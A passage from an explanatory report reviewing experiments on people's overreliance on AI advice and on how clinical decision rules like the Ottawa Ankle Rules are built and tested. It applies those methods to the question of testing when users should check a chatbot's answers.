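As Guo and colleagues' distinction implies, a warning can make people follow an AI less often without helping them choose when to follow it. For example, highlighting reduced overreliance in the law school test, where half the advice was right. Participants with highlighting made the correct choice in about 57% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 55% for those with ordinary advice. If the AI had been right in 90% of disagreements and people had behaved the same way, highlighting would have made decisions worse, with 53% correct compared with 64% for ordinary advice.

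An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make a discouraging warning look more useful than it would be with a good AI. The disclaimer would still do better in this calculation, at about 70%, because people who saw it followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation or a link gives users something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants could open any links it gave, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

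| What Theta gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers probably matched what many participants already believed.

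Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good triage rule should, even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, explanations would lead to more right answers than sources once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. Persuading people to accept its many right answers would then matter more than warning them about its few wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, giving people both explanations and sources would do better still.

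Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. The researchers found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. A triage rule of rejecting any answer whose explanation contradicts itself requires no knowledge of the subject. On this small set, it would have caught only a quarter of the wrong answers (25% sensitivity) but accepted all of the right ones (100% specificity).

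Experts may get more from an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They kept GPT-4's own mistakes rather than planting errors.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A single diagnosis and a ranked list of five diagnoses produced smaller gains, which could be due to chance. The list also seems to have misled radiologists. When GPT-4's first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists with the list repeated that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% with either of the other formats.

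Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it listed several diagnoses, its first choice was right in 65%. The reasoning format had no clear advantage when the researchers looked only at cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong. That comparison left out the cases where the format changed whether GPT-4 was right, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning helped radiologists find errors.

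### Forced pauses

A stronger measure is to make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Common versions delay the suggestion, show it only on request, or require the person to answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, on decisions about nutrition. Participants who used them overrelied on the AI less than people who saw explanations of its suggestions. But the better people performed with a design, the less they tended to trust and like it, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. These designs may therefore do little for people who use a chatbot to save effort.

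Later results suggest that forced pauses can also cause underreliance. Bo and colleagues' implied answer forces a pause because people have to work out the advice. On the bean task, it reduced the share of participants who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Participants may have decided that working out the advice wasn't worth the effort.

Everyone in that experiment also had to answer before seeing any advice. Participants given ordinary advice still switched to the AI's wrong answer in 56% of the cases where it differed from their own. Answering first therefore doesn't prevent overreliance, but the experiment can't show how much it helps because no group saw the advice immediately.

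Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people working with a chatbot that gave planted false information. Those who accepted more of it tended to start without reading the task properly and to copy and paste often. The researchers suggest that software could look for this behaviour and interrupt only users who seem to be overrelying, but they did not test such interruptions.

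Most of this research concerns choices with right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that people who write with AI want to work without interruption. Rather than interrupt participants, its researchers told them about values the AI might have, which reduced their reliance on it. Relying less on AI could protect a writer's own voice, but it doesn't necessarily improve the writing.

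### Classes on using AI

Training could help people with many later decisions, including ones made without a warning on the screen. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared 76 French pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who didn't, all aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models work and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

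| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop asked many more follow-up questions and judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but their scores were only slightly higher. They weren't clearly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, so part of the change may have been that they were more willing to reject any prompt.

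The timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which could also have affected the comparison. The workshop did not cover when to avoid AI or how to check facts against other sources, which are the main topics of most triage charts.

Pupils also rated their knowledge of ChatGPT, their trust in it and its usefulness, but these ratings barely correlated with their scores. Although nobody had validated the questionnaire for this age group, the result is a reason to be careful with any rule that depends on users' opinions of their own skill.

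Clerc and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025).

Training may also make people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults to either a tutorial in which they played a language model in training or a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them to donate to charity, pressed them for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). Resisting a fraudster is a good decision, but refusing a charity or a suitable hotel may not be. The researchers didn't measure whether the tutorial helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

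### Doctors with wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors who had studied AI would still follow its mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians completed a 20-hour AI course and then diagnosed six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into GPT-4o's suggestions for one randomly chosen group and gave the other group suggestions without errors. About 70% of each group consulted it, and those who received flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores.

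Twenty hours of training therefore didn't fully protect these doctors. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial that can't isolate the effect of training, because all 60 participants had received it.

A doctor may make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion, just as some people already thought the ball cost 10 cents. A trial by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each conversation and produced suggestions, but the doctors could see them only in a random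 selection of the consultations.

| | AI visible | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's first three | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion | 55.8% | 38.8% |

These figures are adjusted for differences between doctors and cases. The best estimate of the AI's harmful influence is the 17-point difference, not the 56%, and that difference could be due to chance.

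Doctors also agreed with the AI's correct suggestions more often when they could see them, in about 82% of those consultations compared with 64% when they couldn't. Having the AI available helped overall, but the doctors without it weren't allowed to use reference works either, as they could in ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The cases were deliberately difficult, which helps explain why the AI's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations.

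The AI seemed to help most on hard cases and to do slight harm on the easiest ones. This may not justify the triage rule "Use the AI when the case is hard", because the researchers classified cases as hard if doctors without AI did badly on them in this same trial. Some of those doctors would have done badly by chance, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit on "hard" cases. To follow the rule, a doctor would also have to judge difficulty before knowing the answer.

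### Rules learned from people's and the AI's errors

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, came closest to deriving a triage rule from data. Their program, IntegrAI, finds kinds of case in which people should change how they use a particular AI. It works as follows:

1. People do a task alone and with the AI. Researchers record their answers, the AI's answers, the right answers, and when people chose to use the AI's.
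2. Software converts each image or question into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, as if on a map.
3. The program searches this map for a region in which one instruction, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors compared with people's existing habits. It sets limits on the region's size and looks for regions where the same instruction suits most cases.
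4. It adds the region to the rule and searches for another. Where regions overlap, the majority of their instructions decides. Outside all regions, people carry on as before.
5. A language model compares examples from inside and outside each region and writes a description. The program finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, then has the model rewrite the description with these in mind. It can repeat this several times.
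6. People learn the rule through lessons. In each one, a person attempts a case, finds out whether she and the AI were right, and then sees the region's description, the instruction, and how accurate people and the AI are there.

The third step measures an instruction's gain, which is the number of errors people make now minus the number they would make if they followed it. Suppose a region contains 100 night-time images. People get 70 right with their present habits, the AI alone gets 85 right, and people alone get 75 right. "Use the AI" has a gain of 15 and "ignore the AI" has a gain of 5, so the program chooses the first. If people already got 85 right because they followed the AI at night, "use the AI" would have no gain, and the rule wouldn't need to mention night-time images. By contrast, most entries in a published list of tasks may be instructions that people already follow.

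The fifth step corrects descriptions that are too broad. In the researchers' example, the region consists of motorways without cars at night, but the first description mentions only motorways at night. Given a similar image of a busy city street, the model adds that the road is uncongested. In earlier work by the same group, people had to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so accurately.

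Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, groups of 50 people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the rule's instructions on screen as they worked.

| | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
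| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen instructions | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after lessons, with on-screen instructions | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the road images, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, which was significant even after correcting for multiple comparisons. People who took the lessons also did better than the AI alone or people without it, which is unusual in this field. On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that there was little to teach, and that its explanations often already indicated uncertainty. Showing the instructions without lessons didn't clearly help on either task.

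It is less certain that the rules themselves caused the improvement on the road images. Another group, which practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method but received no descriptions or instructions, scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not a significant improvement over people who had AI but no lessons, and suggest that their own rules caused the improvement. But the gap between 80.4% and 82.6% could easily be due to chance, and practice with feedback may have provided much of the benefit.

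All participants also saw a card with facts about the AI, so the trial measured what the lessons added to basic information. For the road images, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. Nobody could use these figures to decide when to trust the AI, because a person who can count the traffic lights already knows whether there are any. Weather and the type of road are better cues, since people can often see them even when they can't see a traffic light.

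Blanchard and colleagues also report that, in three tasks studied by Cabrera and colleagues, describing where an AI tends to fail helped people check for errors and rely on the AI appropriately. Mozannar and colleagues point out that Cabrera's team used simulated AI systems and made up the descriptions of their behaviour, whereas IntegrAI has to find a real AI's weaknesses.

Like the trained predictors described earlier, this method suits the organisation that runs a benefits chatbot better than it suits the carer. Somebody must repeat it when the model changes, and also when people's habits do. For example, the organisation might find that people trust the chatbot too much on benefits with separate Scottish rules, and tell them to check those answers first.

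### No trial of a published chart

None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate tested a published chart that tells people when to use AI. The studies also did not compare topics to see whether people check more carefully when they know AI is prone to errors on a topic. Lists and traffic lights that sort by task rely on people doing so.

The available trials are imperfect substitutes, partly because they differ in what they compared and in how often the AI was wrong.

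| Trial | Comparison group | Did it measure underreliance? | Source of the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Ordinary AI advice | Yes | Researchers made half the law school advice wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | Same people, without explanations or sources | Yes | Researchers made half the answers wrong |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists without AI | Yes | GPT-4's own errors on difficult cases |
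| Clerc and colleagues | Pupils without the workshop | Partly, through rejected good prompts | Researchers made half the prompts incomplete |
| Fan and colleagues | People who watched a video | No | Not applicable, as the test was persuasion |
| NEJM Clinician, on Qazi's trial | Trained doctors with error-free advice | Main outcome was an overall score | Researchers inserted errors |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Same doctors, without AI | Yes, through agreement with right suggestions | The assistant's own errors on difficult cases |
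| Mozannar and colleagues | People with AI but no lessons | Only through overall accuracy | The AI's own errors on blurred images and selected exam subjects |

Even the trials that kept the AI's own errors used difficult material, so the AI was wrong far more often than a good chatbot would be on everyday questions.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the trial most like a test of a traffic light. It randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to evaluate six cases with AI recommendations. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, one group also sees the AI's usual accuracy and a coloured signal of its confidence in each case. The comparison group sees the same kind of recommendations without these additions, so the design can separate the effect of the signals from that of the AI.

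The entry's main question is whether the coloured signals reduce uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. A doctor who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly on that measure. To show that the signals improve decisions, a trial must also count the correct recommendations that doctors reject.

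## How clinical decision rules are built and tested

If a trial counted only the problems people missed, a doctor who X-rayed every sore ankle would get a nearly perfect score. Canadian emergency doctors came close to doing that in the early 1990s. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995) found that doctors at eight hospitals had sent 83% of adults with ankle injuries for an ankle X-ray. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) reports that fewer than 15% of people who come to an emergency department with a sprained ankle have a fracture.

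A clinical decision rule is a short list of findings, chosen from data on real patients, that indicates whether to give a test or treatment. Stiell's team developed one, the Ottawa Ankle Rules, to reduce needless X-rays without missing fractures. The main studies appeared between 1992 and 1995.

### Choosing the questions

Researchers build such a rule from patients whose outcome they can establish. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, review the recommended method, which for an injury works roughly like this:

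1. Researchers list findings that might matter, such as swelling, tenderness at particular points and difficulty walking.
2. Doctors record all of these for every patient before the X-ray, so that the result can't influence what they write down.
3. Somebody who doesn't know the findings reads the X-ray.
4. Two doctors examine some of the patients separately, and the researchers drop findings on which they often disagree.
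5. A statistical method selects the few findings that together best separate patients with fractures from those without.

For the Canadian C-Spine Rule, a later rule about neck injuries, doctors recorded 20 findings on each of 8,924 patients before any X-ray (Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2007, *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*).

The ankle rules come from recursive partitioning, a statistical method that splits patients into smaller and smaller groups. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. The program tries every finding and picks the one that best separates fractures from sprains, say whether the patient can walk four steps. Of the 300 who can't, 100 have a fracture. The program then splits the other 700 by tenderness on the outer side of the ankle, and finds 40 fractures among the 250 who are tender there. Among the remaining 450 patients,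 the last 10 fractures are all in the 60 who are tender on the inner side. That leaves 390 patients with no fractures, who could safely go without an X-ray.

The actual rule is nearly as short. A patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an ankle X-ray if any of these is true:

- Pressing the back edge or tip of the outer ankle bone hurts.
- Pressing the back edge or tip of the inner ankle bone hurts.
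- The patient couldn't walk four steps, either straight after the injury or in the emergency department.

A similar set of questions, with two different pressure points, covers the middle of the foot. The doctor can answer every question by pressing on a spot or watching the patient. She does not have to rate her own competence to judge the ankle, as users of Tiulkanov's chart have to rate their expertise.

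### Why the rule accepts so many false alarms

A rule may be overfitted to the patients it was developed on, so researchers test it on new ones. In 1993, *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* reported that refined rules caught all 50 fractures around the ankle and all 19 in the middle of the foot. With only 50 ankle fractures, the true sensitivity could still have been as low as 93%.

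Bachmann and colleagues later combined 27 studies with 15,581 patients. The rule missed a fracture in only 47 of them. If 15% of the patients had fractures, the rule missed about 2% of fractures. Average sensitivity was between 96% and just under 100%, depending on the kind of study. Specificity, the share of unbroken ankles that the rule cleared, ranged from 10% to 79%. They suspect it varied because doctors differ in how they press and patients differ in how readily they express pain.

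Suppose the rule has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 40%, and 150 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. The rule then flags 657 patients for an X-ray, of whom 510 (78%) have no fracture. It clears the other 343, of whom 3 have a fracture.

This trade-off is worthwhile because doctors were previously X-raying almost everybody. Most of the 510 would have had an X-ray anyway, and the rule spares up to 343 others from having one. A missed fracture can cause lasting disability, while a needless X-ray takes some time and money and exposes the patient to some radiation. If doctors had been X-raying nobody, the same rule would have added 657 X-rays. AI users who seldom check answers are closer to that situation.

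### Did doctors order fewer X-rays?

An accurate rule has no effect if doctors ignore it. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) compared two hospitals over five-month periods before and after one of them introduced the rule. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that introduced it and rose by 2% at the other. Including the second hospital helps rule out other changes over the same period, such as tighter budgets, as the cause of the fall.

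The trial at eight hospitals was much larger, with 12,777 patients. More than 200 doctors heard a one-hour lecture and received pocket cards, and posters went up in each department. The share of patients sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% in the year before to 60.9% in the year after, and the drop was significant at every hospital. Among patients without a fracture, those who weren't X-rayed spent an average of 54 minutes in the department, compared with 87 minutes for those who were.

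Doctors could still order an X-ray whatever the rule recommended, and this seems to have made using the rule safer. As doctors applied it, the rule would have missed six of 1,090 important fractures, but they X-rayed those patients anyway, mostly because of severe swelling. The trial therefore measured what doctors do when they combine a rule with their own judgement, which is also how most people would use a chart about AI.

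The study's evidence on missed fractures is weaker. Researchers telephoned patients after ten days and found a late-diagnosed fracture in 7 of the 1,301 who had had no X-ray (0.5%) and in 3 of the 732 who had had one (0.4%). The doctor had applied the rule correctly in only one of the seven cases, and all ten patients recovered fully. But ten fractures are too few to rule out a modest increase in missed fractures, and the researchers had no figures from the year before.

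### Five levels of evidence

Each of these studies supports a different claim. Cowley and colleagues reproduce a scale by Reilly and Evans that sets out what doctors may do with a rule at each stage of testing.

| Level | What researchers have done | What doctors may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Derivation | Selected findings from patients with known outcomes | Not use it on patients yet |
| 2. Narrow validation | Tested the finished rule on new patients in one setting | Use it cautiously on similar patients |
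| 3. Broad validation | Tested it in varied settings, with many kinds of patient and doctor | Trust its predictions |
| 4. Narrow impact study | Shown in one setting that it improves doctors' decisions | Use it cautiously for decisions in similar settings |
| 5. Broad impact study | Shown the same in varied settings | Use it in varied settings, confident that patients will benefit |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for AI. At level 3, doctors can trust the rule's low-risk classifications, but they still don't know whether having the rule improves their decisions.

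Tiulkanov's chart and the other rules in circulation are below level 1, since nobody selected their questions from outputs known to be right or wrong. By medicine's standard for new rules, they aren't ready for use. Mozannar's team learned its rules for spotting traffic lights from data and tested them on new participants, but only for one AI on one set of blurred images.

Most medical rules don't get past the early stages of testing either. Cowley and colleagues cite a review of 101 rules for children, in which 17% had undergone narrow validation, 8% broad validation and none an impact study. Of 434 rules for primary care, 12 had an impact study. A later review found 18 such studies in primary care, and the rule improved the main outcome in 10 of them.

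Clinical decision rules can fail badly when tested on new patients. One rule for detecting serious bacterial infections in feverish children did so much worse on new patients that it was useless. It failed even though its developers had patient data and statistical methods, which is a reason to be cautious about charts for when to rely on AI that were made without either.

### Rules compared with doctors' own judgement

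A validated rule may still be no better than the doctors it is supposed to help. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that compared a rule with doctors' judgement on the same patients. The studies covered 13 conditions and yielded 46 comparisons. For each comparison, the review looked at how many patients the rule classified as not having the condition, and how many of those patients did have it.

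| Missed diagnoses with the rule | Comparisons | False alarms with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than with doctors' judgement | 2 | More in both |
| About the same | 36 | Fewer in 9 |
| More | 8 | Fewer in 2 |

The rule did not do better on both counts in any comparison. The nine comparisons with similar misses and fewer false alarms are successes, since those rules would have spared patients a test. But they are a minority, even among rules that researchers had already derived from data and were testing on a new group of patients.

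A rule for blood clots in the lungs, PERC, is one of the two that missed fewer diagnoses. Doctors can rule out a clot without further tests if none of its criteria is present. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients, 7% of whom had a clot, PERC had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%. Doctors who judged a patient's risk to be below 15% counted as clearing the patient, and by that standard they had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 69%. For every 1,000 patients, that means:

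| | Clots missed | False alarms | Patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 20 | 289 | 662 |
| PERC | 3 | 698 | 236 |

PERC would find 17 more clots than the doctors but raise about 409 more false alarms, or 24 for each extra clot. That is better if missing a clot is more than 24 times as bad as testing a healthy patient, which it may well be, since such clots can kill. The doctors have a higher average of sensitivity and specificity, 70% to about 61%, but that average treats the two kinds of error as equally important.

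Sanders and colleagues think that most differences between rules and doctors come from the risk threshold each uses. Doctors who cleared only patients with a risk below 5% would also have missed fewer clots and raised more false alarms. Similarly, an AI triage rule could catch more errors simply because it tells users to check more often.

The Ottawa Ankle Rules perform poorly in this review. In the largest of its three ankle studies, with 647 patients, doctors and the rule both had a sensitivity of 98%, but the doctors' specificity was 66% and the rule's was 26%. On these figures, doctors would have ordered far fewer X-rays by following their own opinion than by following the rule.

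Yet when hospitals introduced the rule, doctors ordered fewer X-rays, probably because doctors don't always act on their opinions. The doctors in the comparison probably knew that every patient would have an X-ray, so they could say "no fracture" without any risk. Cowley and colleagues note that in ordinary practice, doctors had ordered many X-rays even though most of them thought a fracture highly unlikely. The rule may have helped more by giving doctors a reason to act on their judgement than by improving it.

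Comparing answers on paper can therefore overstate or understate a rule's effect. Someone in an experiment might say she would check a chatbot's figure but not do so at work. Or she might already know which answers are doubtful and need only a reminder to check them.

Of the review's 31 studies, 27 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many of them, doctors filled in a structured form, which may have made their judgement better than usual. Researchers also generally applied the rule themselves. None of the studies compared doctors who had a rule with doctors who didn't, which is the comparison that matters most for a chart that someone would consult at their desk.

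One study suggests that a rule and a doctor can complement each other. For patients with suspected appendicitis, a scoring rule alone had a sensitivity of 90%. Surgeons who saw the score but made their own decision missed no cases, and their specificity was almost the same as the rule's. It isn't clear how much the score contributed, because nobody recorded what the surgeons would have decided without it.

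### Do doctors know and use the rules?

Clinicians also have to know about a rule and use it. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 studies of validated rules. In the median study, 71% of clinicians had heard of the Ottawa Ankle Rules and 57% said they used them most of the time. For the Ottawa Knee Rules, both figures were 18%. Awareness of the ankle rules ranged from 99% in Canada to 10% in a single Australian study of clinical educators.

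Telling people about a rule has mixed effects. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which pop-up reminders in patients' records raised use of the ankle rules from 62% to 93%, though they may also have increased ankle X-rays. In another trial, meetings and printed materials about the ankle rules reduced X-rays. But a similar campaign for a head injury rule, with reminders and guidelines added, increased CT scans. Promoting a rule meant to reduce testing can therefore increase it, perhaps because a reminder draws attention to patients whom doctors would otherwise have sent home.

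Doctors also use rules incorrectly. In the Netherlands, many family doctors use the Oudega rule to exclude blood clots in the leg. It is one of the few primary-care rules to have passed derivation, broad validation and several impact studies. Even so, Heerink, Oudega and colleagues (*Clinical decision rules in primary care*, 2023) report that doctors often apply it wrongly or to only some of the eligible patients, and that it misses more clots as a result. They attribute the misuse to time pressure and to the rule having seven items for a condition that family doctors seldom suspect.

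They also recommend "two-way" rules, which give a course of action for each verdict. A patient with a low Oudega score gets a blood test, and one with a high score gets an ultrasound scan. When a rule gives an instruction for only one group, doctors may be unsure what to do with the other patients and order more tests. Tiulkanov's chart has a similar gap. A carer who reaches "unsafe" still doesn't know where else to find the answer, and an instruction such as "Ring the advice line" would fix that.

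### Testing a triage rule for AI

The same method would work for AI outputs, with some changes. Suppose a charity gives its benefits advisers a chatbot and wants a rule for when they should check its answers. The charity could start by collecting consecutive questions from advisers' real work, along with the chatbot's answers. If it picked only tricky questions or planted errors, the sample would contain far more mistakes than advisers see in real work, and a different mix of them.

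Next, the charity needs a reference standard, which serves the same purpose as the X-ray. Two benefits specialists could separately judge whether each answer would lead a client to the wrong decision, and a third could settle disagreements. They shouldn't know whether the rule flagged an answer, because a flag might make them look harder for a fault.

The specialists would have to mark the answers that the rule clears as well as those it flags. Otherwise, the errors it misses would go uncounted and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. The specialists also need sources that are independent of the rule. If the rule includes checking a figure against the linked page, and the specialists rely on the same page, neither check will reveal that the page is for England.

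To choose the questions, advisers would record a number of possible warning signs for each answer before they learn whether it was right. For example:

- Does this benefit have separate rules in Scotland?
- Does the linked page contain the figure?
- Does the chatbot give the same amount in a new chat?

Recursive partitioning could then show which of these signs separate wrong answers from right ones. A common guideline is to have at least ten errors for each sign considered, so ten signs would need at least 100 errors. Researchers disagree about whether ten errors per sign is enough.

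Different advisers must also reach the same verdicts when they use the rule. To test this, two advisers would apply it separately to the same answers, and the charity would calculate kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, their agreement is 30 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the Canadian C-Spine Rule, kappa was 0.63 in the 142 patients whom two doctors assessed.

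In that rule's validation, doctors were supposed to test how far the patient could turn their neck, but they skipped this step for 845 of 8,283 patients. The researchers excluded those 845 patients, seven of whom had important injuries, when they calculated the rule's sensitivity of 99.4%. Advisers will surely sometimes skip opening a link, so the charity should report results for all the answers, including those where the adviser didn't finish the rule.

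Finally, a similar group of advisers would judge the same answers without the rule. Because a rule can catch more errors just by flagging more answers, the charity could have these advisers rank the answers from most to least doubtful and compare equal numbers. If the rule flags 35% of answers, the charity would compare those with the 35% that the unaided advisers doubt most. If the advisers' set contains just as many errors, the rule's questions add nothing to their own judgment. The charity could make the same comparison with the chatbot's own confidence scores.

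### How many outputs a test needs

Cowley and colleagues say a validation study needs at least 100 events, and ideally 200, where an event is a patient who has the condition. For a triage rule, an event is a wrong output, so the size of the study depends on the number of errors rather than the number of outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs needed for 100 errors | Outputs needed for 200 errors |
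|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Testing a rule on fewer errors leaves its sensitivity very uncertain. If a rule flags 18 of 20 errors, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it flags 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%. The test must also use errors that weren't used to build the rule, so a charity that used 2,000 outputs to choose its questions would need another 2,000 to test them.

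Marking the answers is the most expensive step. If two specialists each spend ten minutes on every answer, 2,000 answers take about 670 hours. A government department or the company that makes the chatbot could afford that, but a small charity could not. Marking would cost far less where a database already holds the right answers, such as the current rate of each benefit.

Suppose an organisation saves effort by checking only the outputs that the rule clears, and finds no errors in 300 of them. If 1% of cleared outputs were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The result therefore shows only that the true error rate is probably below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked, so a limit of 0.1% would require 3,000 outputs without an error.

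Even then, the rule may be no better than picking answers at random. If the chatbot gets one in 200 answers wrong, 300 answers picked at random will contain no errors 22% of the time. To find out, the charity would have to compare the error rate among the cleared answers with the rate among all answers.

### A trial of the rule in use

The charity would need an impact trial to find out whether advisers make better decisions with the rule. Cowley and colleagues recommend randomising whole centres rather than individuals, because an adviser who has the chart may show it to a colleague who is supposed to work without it. They cite four centres in each group as the absolute minimum.

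The trial that Stiell's team planned for the Canadian C-Spine Rule is a good model. The team planned to match 12 hospitals in pairs by how often they X-rayed necks, then randomly choose one in each pair to introduce the rule. They would compare the year before the rule was introduced, the year after, and a third year to see whether the effect faded, with about 4,800 patients in each. A third year would be valuable for AI, because people may follow a new chart for a month and then forget it.

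A control group is even more important for AI than for X-rays, because the developer might release a better model halfway through the study. Errors would then fall in every office, and researchers who compared only before and after would wrongly attribute the improvement to the rule. They can avoid this by giving every office the same chatbot and comparing those that have the rule with those that don't.

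The charity would count the wrong chatbot answers that end up in clients' claims, the right answers that advisers reject, and the time spent on each case. Suppose 3% of claims contain a chatbot error without the rule, and the charity wants to detect a fall to 1.5%. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size), it would need about 1,530 claims in each group if the claims were independent. But claims from the same office resemble each other because the advisers share habits and clients. If each office supplied 100 claims and the correlation between them were only 0.01, the charity would need about twice as many, or 3,050 claims from 31 offices in each group.

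Changes in behaviour can be detected with far fewer cases. For their trial at eight hospitals, Stiell and colleagues calculated that 293 patients per hospital in each period would be enough to detect a fall in the X-ray rate from 80% to 70%. Similarly, a few hundred cases could show whether a chart makes advisers open the linked page more often. The charity could then combine that result with the rule's sensitivity and the advisers' catch rate to estimate how many errors the rule prevents. Cowley and colleagues recommend this kind of modelling before a full trial, but not in place of one.

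### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The injuries that clinical rules assess are more stable than AI systems, which can change with each software release. A broken ankle hurts in the same places in Tehran as in Ottawa. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) found that the rule caught all 37 fractures among 200 patients in Tehran. Medical rules do go out of date when new tests appear, but slowly. Heerink and colleagues complain that the Oudega rule has hardly changed in about 25 years.

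Unlike signs of injury, which depend on human anatomy, the warning signs in AI outputs can change from one model to the next. An answer without a link might be more likely to be wrong in one model, but that sign would be useless in another model whose developer has trained it to add a link to every answer. New models arrive within months, so a rule could easily be obsolete by the end of the third year of an impact trial like the one planned for neck injuries.

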